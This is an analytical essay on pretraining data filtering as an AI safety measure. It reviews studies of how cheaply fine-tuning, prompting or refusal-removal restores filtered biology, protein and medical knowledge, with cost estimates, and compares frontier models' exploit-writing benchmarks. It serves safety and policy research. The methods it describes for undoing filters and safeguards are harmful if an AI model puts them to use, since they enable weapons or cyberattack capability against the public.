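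The performance gap caused by filtering and the relative compute needed to close it can move in opposite directions. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on medicine but needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. A developer could therefore truthfully report that filtering works better on larger models, even though an attacker would find it relatively easier to undo.

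### What filtering does to test scores

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a small language model to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each dataset.

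On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so Chen and colleagues counted only the part above that:

share of the ability kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Anthropic reported that filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing by 33%. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so the reduction was 2.9 percentage points. The experiment shows that a filter can affect one subject and largely spare the others, but not how much a strong model would lose. Chen and colleagues did not try to retrain the filtered model and left this for future work.

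OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, a much more capable open-weight model. It filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

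Halving the amount of text has a much smaller effect than removing it, because a model can learn a fact almost as well from twenty-five copies as from fifty. The result suggests that if a filter caught only half the copies of Larkspur's record, a large model might learn the record anyway.

Wallace and colleagues also offered a more hopeful interpretation. If doubling the amount of biology text made no visible difference, training gpt-oss on more of it might not help an attacker much.

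### Removed or merely hidden

A low test score doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or isn't using it. EleutherAI's biology experiment is the best evidence that filtering can remove knowledge.

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Its stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep some of the harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged.

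The test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no visible loss.

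The team then attacked its models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

The team also tested more directly whether filtering removes knowledge or only hides it, by fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles that did not teach the removed subject. If a safeguard only suppresses knowledge, almost any further training may weaken the suppression. This happened with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. The filtered models' scores did not change, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

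Unlearning has the same weakness as circuit breaking. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of an unlearned model's hazardous abilities. Another technique, which did not change the weights, raised the model's biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

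Test scores can make unlearning look more effective than it is. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model was initially much worse at predicting medical text than their filtered models. Once fine-tuning began, the unlearned model recovered almost immediately, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

Filtering doesn't always remove all knowledge of a subject, though, because a model can apparently work out part of it from related material. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Scale, an AI company that studied Evo 2 with Princeton University and other partners, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers.

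Even if filtering keeps all knowledge of the archives out of a model, so that no prompt can extract it, the model may learn the material quickly if someone later supplies it.

### From GPU-hours to dollars

EleutherAI reports that its fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. That makes 34 GPU-hours. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this as the total for the team's four fine-tuning runs. An average run would then take 8.5 GPU-hours. They allow about 10 for a run that adjusts all the model's weights, and assume a price of $5 per GPU-hour:

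10 GPU-hours × $5 = $50

This is why they say undoing EleutherAI's filter would cost less than $100. The estimate is plausible for a model of this size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹, operations. One such chip running at a third of its top speed would take about ten hours. Pretraining used 1,800 times as many tokens, so at the same rate it would have cost about $90,000.

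However, the $50 is the cost of an attack that EleutherAI tried, which is not known to have fully succeeded. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 305 million tokens, while EleutherAI says its models resisted that amount of fine-tuning. Full recovery might cost more than $50, though a better attack might reduce the cost.

EleutherAI points out that anyone with the equipment and skill to fine-tune a model briefly can continue for thousands of steps at very little extra cost, and it doesn't claim that the number of steps is large.

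Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, measured what full recovery required in protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as a chatbot learns from words. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The broadest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of all the sequences.

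The filter worked as intended. As the unfiltered models grew, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of that improvement, but they made 99% of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The largest model needed the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), to predict viral sequences as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning.

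To turn this into dollars, the team assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip works at 34% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. That comes to about 1.21 exaFLOPs per hour. At $4 per hour, the upper end of the range costs:

24 / 1.21 ≈ 19.8 hours, and 19.8 × $4 ≈ $79

The lower end comes to $47. The fine-tuning used at most 1.31 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the about 315 billion used in pretraining. It also made the repaired models slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

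The compute needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, from less than half an exaFLOP for a model with 150 million parameters to between 4.1 and 4.6 exaFLOPs for one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They also found that larger models needed a larger share of pretraining tokens for recovery, whereas Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share.

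The two teams' results may disagree partly because their experiments were set up differently. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters as any model in either study, so it matters a good deal which trend continues at larger sizes.

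### Making relearning harder

Two of the teams tried to strengthen a filter by combining it with another measure. EleutherAI mixed in documents that contained false information about dangerous biology, hoping that a model taught falsehoods would be harder to retrain than one taught nothing on the subject. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The team suspects that the false documents taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

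In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a method they call suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web text and, at regular intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Then they fine-tuned it on medical research papers and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

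Their largest model had 1.03 billion parameters and about 20 pretraining tokens for each one, or 20.6 billion in total. With document filtering alone, it caught up after 0.10 million tokens:

0.10 million / 20,600 million ≈ 0.0005% of pretraining

With document filtering alone, the model needed about 0.1 million tokens to relearn the ability, which is about as much text as one novel. Token filtering raised the number to 0.23 million, and unlearning on top of document filtering raised it to 0.15 million. Document filtering and suppression together raised it to 2.09 million, or 0.010% of pretraining, about 20 times as much as document filtering alone.

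Suppression also took more tokens to undo in larger models, rising from 0.39 million for the smallest to 2.09 million for the largest. The number needed to undo document filtering alone fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, although the largest model was pretrained on nine times as much text.

At the largest size, the suppressed model did somewhat worse than the model with filtering alone on questions about biology, a neighbouring subject, but it predicted general text almost as well. For vulnerability archives, the neighbouring subject would be ordinary secure programming, where a developer would be much less willing to accept worse performance.

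Every model caught up within the amount of fine-tuning Glarou and Jaggi tried. They describe these amounts, which reach twenty novels' worth of text, as small in absolute terms.

### Why 300 million and 0.10 million can both be right

The table shows the relearning results. Each token in the protein study is an amino acid, so only that study's percentages can be compared with the other results, and only roughly.

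| Study and method | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, document filtering | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.06% | Models resisted this much |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins removed | 3 billion | 315 billion | At most 1.31 billion | At most 0.4% | Model caught up |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Model caught up |
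| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% | Model caught up |

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training their model needed to match an unfiltered one, while EleutherAI reported how much fine-tuning it tried. This difference in measurement can't explain the 3,000-fold gap between the figures, because if the experiments were otherwise alike, EleutherAI's models would have caught up almost immediately.

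The two teams also tested for different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. Fine-tuning on such papers teaches a model some medicine, but also how the papers are written, including their headings, abbreviations and style of reporting results. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages and did not get this fine-tuning. The filtered model could therefore predict the papers as well as the unfiltered one despite having learned less medicine.

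Their own results give some support to this explanation. They kept fine-tuning the two largest suppressed models well after these had matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers. Even at the end, the suppressed models were worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone. Two models can therefore predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one and still differ in what they know.

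EleutherAI's questions are about particular facts, many of which probably appear in only a few documents. A model can't answer the questions just by learning the style of the field.

EleutherAI's models were also nearly seven times as large and were trained on 27 times as much text. Their unfiltered version had probably learned more about the subject, so the filtered ones had more to learn to catch up. The subjects differ too. Specialised virology is easier to isolate than medicine, which appears in so many kinds of text that a model will learn some of it from whatever a document filter leaves behind and will start relearning from a higher level.

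Asking a model questions about specific knowledge seems a better way to judge whether it could help an attacker than measuring its prediction loss, so EleutherAI's result is the more relevant of the two. Unlike the other result, however, it has no measured end point.

### What the prices leave out

Both dollar figures cover only computing. Anyone restoring a missing subject also needs the text and enough skill to train a model on it.

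EleutherAI expects an attacker's main obstacle in biology to be getting the text for fine-tuning. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its questions and documents, and EleutherAI thinks collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. On those figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

Anyone can download vulnerability archives, so they don't offer that protection. The protein study is a closer match in this respect because most viral sequences are also public, which is why Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding data.

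The skill needed to undo a filter is also becoming easier to get. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a person with no expertise in biology used an AI coding agent to undo the filter on Evo 2 in one weekend.

Not every attacker would have to retrain a filtered model. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, with the refusals trained out. If one person retrained a model on a filtered subject and uploaded it, everyone else could download it, so the work of relearning would protect the public only until then.

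Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that a developer could restore filtered material to a model fairly efficiently, and they expect restoring it to remain "quite expensive" for an adversary. That would resolve the tension in the precautionary argument, which requires relearning to be cheap for developers but too expensive for attackers. But a ransomware gang, or even a teenager, could afford $79. The difference in cost that Rathi and Radford expect would have to come from much larger models or from data that attackers can't get.

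A filter could still help against people who never try to retrain a model. Many unskilled attackers would probably download whichever model is popular and ask it questions. A filtered model would be less useful to them until someone published a retrained copy and they heard about it.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

EleutherAI's filtered models did nearly as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a prompt can supply missing knowledge without retraining.

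Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking were much worse at using the supplied passages. The two methods have different weaknesses, so EleutherAI recommends combining them. However, no combination worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and supplied the passage.

Filtering can also make it easier to train a model to refuse, which matters mainly for hosted models. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model trained without medical terms declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

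EleutherAI adds that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could do the search without it. This argument is reasonable for a fact about a virus but less convincing for an exploit, because a model can adapt an exploit as well as find it.

### From biology facts to exploit skill

EleutherAI suggests that filtering is better at removing scientific facts than tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. In EleutherAI's view, a model can be toxic without knowing anything in particular, but a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't learn it.

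A model can learn some facts only from a vulnerability record, its advisory or a text that repeats them. One example is that Larkspur versions before 4.2 don't check permissions. A filter that caught every copy should remove this fact about as well as EleutherAI's filter removed facts about viruses. But the fact would be very easy to put back, because it fits in one sentence of a prompt.

Turning a flaw into a working attack takes skill as well as facts. The model has to read unfamiliar code, guess how the program will behave, and revise the guess when the first attempt fails. It may learn some of this from exploit archives, but it may also learn it from ordinary code, which no one proposes to filter.

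Rathi and Radford recognise this problem in their own method. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but a developer wants to remove text that builds the unwanted ability, which isn't always the same text. For hacking, a tutorial on debugging crashes might build more ability than a hundred CVE records, and a filter aimed at vulnerability archives would not remove it. They also warn that the benefits of filtering could shrink again in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

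The protein study has evidence on both sides. When the team trained its largest filtered model to predict mutation effects using only non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the original gap. On a separate set of viral proteins, the same training closed only 33%. Material that a filter allows can therefore replace part of what it removes. But the unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. When the team removed only some virus families, predictions worsened mostly for those families, which suggests that the models needed examples of each one.

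Writing exploits seems closer to ordinary programming than to modeling virus families. A model that has never seen an attack on a missing permission check could probably still write one, because it can work out from the code what the missing check allows. The protein models had no comparable way to reason about a virus family they had never seen. If exploits worked like virus families, the model would be bad at writing this attack even if it knew many others.

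Another difference from biology is that a computer can often check within seconds whether an exploit worked, while a biologist may wait weeks for a laboratory result. A model can therefore learn from its own failed attempts without reading any archive.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss reflect this difference. To find out how dangerous someone could make the model in biology, Wallace and colleagues trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they had it practise on challenges from security competitions. They had briefly tried fine-tuning it on examples instead, but this did very little.

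Counting tokens of text may therefore be the wrong way to estimate the cost of relearning exploit skill. Practice usually takes more computing than reading. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on practice, and even then gpt-oss remained behind o3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. So exploit skill may be harder to filter out than facts about biology, but also more expensive to restore if a filter did remove it.

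The AI developer Thinking Machines is similarly cautious. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes using data curation to reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

Moonshot tested the exploit skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its cyber filter, but did not measure how much training the filtered model would need to catch up. The filtered weights are now public, so outsiders could measure this by training the model until its score rises from 81.0% to the unfiltered model's 90.5%.

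## Whether models need the archives to be good at exploitation

The filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81.0% of Moonshot's exploit tasks. It may have kept that skill because its predecessor had already learned from the archives, or because a strong model doesn't depend on them much. Anthropic's Claude models are the best public evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of training for several of them, and it has published how well those models find and exploit flaws.

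### Memory, ability and search

Suppose someone asks a model to get into an office's copy of Larkspur 4.1. The model might remember from a CVE record that versions before 4.2 don't check permissions. If it remembers nothing about Larkspur, it might read the program's code, notice the missing check and work out what that allows. Or it might search the web, find the advisory and the proof-of-concept exploit, and adapt the exploit to the office's version.

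A filter limits what a model can recall about known vulnerabilities, but the model can still search for vulnerabilities itself. Filtering weakens this general ability only to the extent that the model would have learned how attacks work from the archives and couldn't have learned it from ordinary code. So the value of a filter depends on how much of a model's skill at exploitation comes from memory, which may differ between weak and strong models.

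Small models seem to benefit from training on the archives. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on archive data raised a small model's scores for writing exploits. But the more capable models that worry governments may gain less, just as experts usually gain less from worked examples than beginners do.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

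Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after it gave selected companies access to its Mythos Preview model. It said it had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training without reducing its other abilities, but didn't describe the method. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, could not remember another developer deliberately weakening a frontier model.

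Opus 4.7 was noticeably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two similar at cyber tasks. Their scores were also similar on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description of it. Opus 4.7 triggered 73.1% of the flaws, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists 74% for Opus 4.6. General progress may have improved the skill while the experiment held it down, or the skill may not have grown and the experiment may have had no effect. Telling these explanations apart would require a second Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment.

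Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the company avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially on them as it became more capable in general.

The improvement is clearest on a test that Anthropic built with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147. It has to choose a promising one and turn it into an exploit that reads a secret file. The test has 250 trials, five for each group. In May, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 22 trials (8.8%). Opus 5, released eight weeks later, did so in 131 (52.4%).

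The table compares these models with Mythos Preview and with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small group in June. In OSS-Fuzz, the model is given an entry point to a real open-source program but no hint about what is wrong with it. ExploitBench gives the model flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and their patches. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many stages.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
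|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets fully exploited | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | – | 2 | 99 | – | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | – | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% |

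Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 scored zero on the Firefox test.

Opus 4.8 did far better than Opus 4.7 on Firefox but no better on OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 4.7 got further on a few targets. But the jump to Opus 5 is too large and consistent to be due to chance. Over the same eight weeks, Anthropic's models also more than doubled their score on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering.

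Sonnet 5, a less capable model, fits the pattern too. Anthropic didn't optimise it for cyber tasks either and attributes what skill it has to general ability. It produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved only 3.3% of CyScenarioBench. Among these models, the more capable ones are better at hacking, even though Anthropic says it didn't set out to teach any of them to hack.

### Avoiding cyber tasks is not filtering

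Anthropic has not said that Opus 5 became good at exploitation without the archives. "Cyber tasks" most likely means practice exercises in the later stages of training. The pretraining data included public web text, and Anthropic hasn't announced that it removed vulnerability archives from that data. Opus 5 was probably trained on many CVE records and a fair number of exploits.

The Opus results suggest that a model can become good at hacking without practising it, but they don't show whether it could do so without text about hacking in its training data.

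Stronger models also tend to remember more rare facts and use them better, so part of the rise from 8.8% to 52.4% could come from Opus 5 getting more out of the archives than Opus 4.8 did. If so, the archives might matter more as models improve, although the models would also get better at exploitation without them.

Opus 5's training data may include patches for the flaws in the Firefox test and discussion of them. The data runs to May 2026, after Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148 and Anthropic wrote about the test in its April material on Mythos Preview. ExploitBench has the same weakness, since people had already published exploits for at least one of its 41 flaws.

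The term "cyber task" is also vague. A model that practises fixing bugs in real projects will probably encounter some security bugs, so Anthropic's statement may be accurate even if the model had a good deal of relevant practice. Outsiders can't check because they can't see the training data.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI warns against treating finding a flaw and exploiting it as one skill. It combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about exploitation, into a single index, on which Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was much weaker, because earlier models were already good at it. Companies using Mythos Preview did report far more flaws, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer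 tool.

Opus 5 shows the same split. It found flaws in almost as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Mythos 5 but fully exploited 4 against 13. On Firefox, the two models made at least some progress about equally often. What differed was how often they finished:

Opus 5: 131 / 218 ≈ 60%

Mythos 5: 221 / 225 ≈ 98%

Anthropic takes the similar rates of partial success on Firefox as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities. That interpretation seems too favorable, because the model is given the crashes in this test. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence, though the three models scoring between 76% and 80% may be near the highest score achievable in practice.

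This gap gives some support to the case for filtering. Opus 5 comes close to Anthropic's best models on programming, and beats them on some tests, yet it trails at exploitation. Programming ability evidently doesn't provide all the skill that exploitation requires. If the rest is specialist knowledge of the kind found in exploit write-ups, a developer might be able to withhold it. Opus 5 can't chain exploits together as Mythos 5 can, which Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid cyber training.

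Mythos Preview makes that explanation less convincing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks either. Its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Yet it fully exploited 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, three times as many as Opus 5, while finding flaws in slightly fewer. Nearly all of Opus 5's shortfall against Mythos 5 on that measure also appears against a model with no cyber training. On Firefox, about half of it does:

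(70.8 − 52.4) / (88.4 − 52.4) = 18.4 / 36 ≈ 0.51

Cyber training could still explain the rest, if Mythos 5 had any, but size is a simpler explanation. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 5, which suggests a much bigger model, though price is only a rough guide to size. Filtering would matter if a bigger model did better because it remembered more obscure exploits, but the advantage might instead come from keeping track of long plans, which filtering wouldn't change.

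There are also reasons to be cautious about the Firefox figures. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4% when Anthropic left out the two easiest flaws. Much of the difference between 52.4% and 88.4% may therefore reflect how reliably each model finds and exploits a couple of easy flaws. Anthropic gave no such breakdown for Opus 5. The test also removes the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so a full exploit in this test wouldn't be a full attack on someone's Firefox.

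OSS-Fuzz has the opposite problem, with so few full exploits that a few lucky runs could change the result. But all the tests show a gap in the same direction, and the gap has persisted. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in its system card. Anthropic (2026) released a newer Opus model, Opus 5.5, in September.

How much the gap matters depends on the target. UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on the same simulated corporate network that Kimi K3 had completed once in ten attempts. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts, about as well as the Mythos models did. On a second network, with antivirus software on every machine and some other basic protections, Opus 5 got as far as step 22 of 23. No earlier model had got that far, though the Mythos models had a higher average.

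No one was defending either network. Their weaknesses included outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are common in many small offices. An attacker targeting such an office may have little use for Mythos 5's extra skill. A filter would remove knowledge of old flaws in old software, which might be more useful to that attacker. The published results don't show how often Opus 5 relied on that knowledge.

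### Flaws that no training data could contain

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. If a flaw becomes public after that date, its archive record can't be in the training data. The model can get information about the flaw only from a prompt or a search, or by finding the flaw independently. Tests on such flaws therefore show what a model can do without having the answer in its training data.

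*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind at Anthropic, using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The researchers chose 12 contracts whose exploits were reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model tested. Each model was given each contract without being told what was wrong with it, and had eight attempts to find a flaw and take the money in a simulation.

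Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds. The next-best model took about $20 million. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on one of the contracts, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 succeeded on another. Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills.

Twelve contracts is a small sample, and smart contracts are short programs compared with a browser. The result also rules out only memory of these particular contracts. The models had probably read about hundreds of earlier thefts from smart contracts, and a new contract can contain the same mistake as an earlier one.

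CyScenarioBench avoids the problem of remembered answers by using private scenarios that its developer, Irregular, wrote from scratch. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of them and Opus 4.8 solved 24.4%, a much smaller gap than on the Firefox test. That would be expected if remembered material had inflated the Firefox score, but the comparison can't settle whether it did because the two tests measure such different skills. CyScenarioBench mostly tests planning a long operation and recovering from mistakes, and a model could be excellent at writing exploits and still lose track of the operation halfway through.

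Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, described a more striking case, which Cheng and colleagues quote. The public exploits for one Chrome flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique.

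If Lee is right, the model could not have learned that technique from any archive. It may still have learned a lot from the public exploits for the same flaw, and it was given the patch in the test. A single case chosen for being impressive is also weak evidence of how often this happens. But it does show that a strong model can do more than repeat or lightly edit what it has read.

Older models depended much more on the information people gave them. In 2024, Fang and colleagues found that a language model exploited far more known flaws when it had the public description of each one. Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of the targets in the OSS-Fuzz test without any descriptions, although it rarely produced a full exploit.

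### What a search can replace

Memorizing the record of a known flaw is becoming less important. Most of this year's CVE records were published after Opus 5's training cutoff, so someone has to supply them or let the model look them up.

Most tests of exploitation give the model information about the flaw. ExploitBench supplies the vulnerable program and the patch. ExploitGym, a larger test with hundreds of real flaws, supplies the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. High scores on these tests show that a model can use such information. Filtering only the vulnerability records out of the training data would probably lower the scores very little, just as supplying facts in the prompt largely made up for EleutherAI's biology filter.

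A search works well when the model knows what to look for. If it can see that an office runs Larkspur 4.1, it only needs to search for that name and version number. Search is much less useful when the model is reading unfamiliar code and doesn't realise that a line is dangerous. An experienced researcher notices a missing permission check because she has seen that mistake many times, but a model that has never seen the mistake may not know there is anything to search for.

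That makes background knowledge the most promising thing to filter, but models probably learn little of it from bare records. A developer who filtered out only Exploit-DB and the CVE List would remove many facts that a model could look up, but keep much of the material that teaches it what to look for.

A company that hosts its model can also stop the search tool from opening exploit archives, although a user could still paste the text in. Developers of open-weight models can't do this because users choose the tools.

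### Separating memory from skill

The Claude results can't show how much a filter would take away, because no one has published results for a Claude model trained without the archives. A better experiment would use two models, identical except that one had the archives in its training data. Researchers would test both on old flaws, which the archives described before the cutoff, and on equally difficult new ones, which came out afterwards. Neither model would have a search tool. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

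| Share of flaws exploited | Old flaws | New flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with the archives | 60% | 50% |
| Model trained without them | 45% | 45% |

Neither model could have remembered the new flaws, so the unfiltered model's 5-point lead on those must come from what the archives taught it about exploitation in general. On the old flaws it leads by 15 points, and the extra 10 come from remembering those particular flaws. The 45% that both models score comes from skill they learned elsewhere.

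An attacker could recover the 10 points with a search but would find it harder to recover the other 5. If researchers repeated the test with search allowed, the gap on old flaws should shrink to about 5 points. If the gap disappeared, the filter would do almost nothing to hinder attackers with internet access.

Moonshot's benchmark resembles the right-hand column, since it uses recently disclosed flaws. If those flaws came out after the training data ended, the filtered model's lower score can't come from missing records of them. The score would have to reflect weaker general skill at exploitation, which is the more useful kind of loss for a filter to cause. But Moonshot also removed practice tasks, and that might explain the whole drop.

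Researchers could run part of this experiment now by comparing an existing model's results on flaws from just before and just after its training cutoff. They would need two sets of flaws of similar difficulty, but no new training. The comparison would give a rough estimate of how much the model relies on remembering particular records. Estimating the rest of the archives' effect requires two models that differ only in whether the archives were filtered from their training data. Moonshot has trained something close to such a pair, but it has released only the filtered model.

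## What defenders would lose

A filter that makes a model worse at exploiting Larkspur may also make it less useful to the people who fix Larkspur, watch for attacks on it or decide how urgently to update it. How much they would lose depends on what information their work requires and whether they can look it up.

### Records, exploits or both

The table lists the main defensive tasks that use vulnerability archives. No experiment has compared all of these tasks, so the entries are judgements based on the nature of each one.

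| Task | Needs records? | Needs exploit code? | Could a lookup replace memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking flaws by urgency | Yes | Sometimes, to check that attackers can reach the flaw | Yes |
| Mapping a flaw to its weakness class | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Writing detection rules | Yes | Usually | Yes, if someone has published an exploit |
| Reviewing new code | Yes, as examples of past mistakes | Rarely | Poorly |
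| Locating a reported flaw in code | Yes | Helpful but not essential | Partly |
| Fixing a flaw | Yes, along with old patches | Yes, to test the fix | Partly |
| Teaching | Yes | Yes, for future penetration testers | Mostly |

Every task uses records, but only some need exploit code, so removing exploit code alone would leave most of this work intact. It would most affect people who write detection rules or check that fixes work. Larkspur's record describes a flaw that lets one user read another's files, but a detection rule has to match the actual request, which is in the proof of concept. However, an analyst writing such a rule can usually paste the exploit or captured traffic into the prompt, so the model's general ability to interpret exploits matters more to her than whether it has memorized this one.

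Ranking flaws depends heavily on vulnerability records, but asking a model to do it from memory would be a mistake even if its developer had filtered nothing. Scores change, attackers start using flaws they had ignored, and the newest records postdate the training data. Memory matters more in code review, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise a flaw won't know what to look up.

### Training small models on security text

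Several companies have trained small open-weight models further on security text and measured the improvement. The most detailed recent example is *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026), from the company Dream. The researchers started with two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The MiST team's source collection held about 220,000 documents. CVE records from the NVD made up 71% of the documents but only 37% of the text, because each record is short. The rest included catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques, detection rules, government guidance, product documentation and Wikipedia articles. The team lists small scripts that imitate attacks, which defenders use to test their alarms, but no exploit archive. MiST therefore provides evidence about records and related material, but little about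 Exploit-DB.

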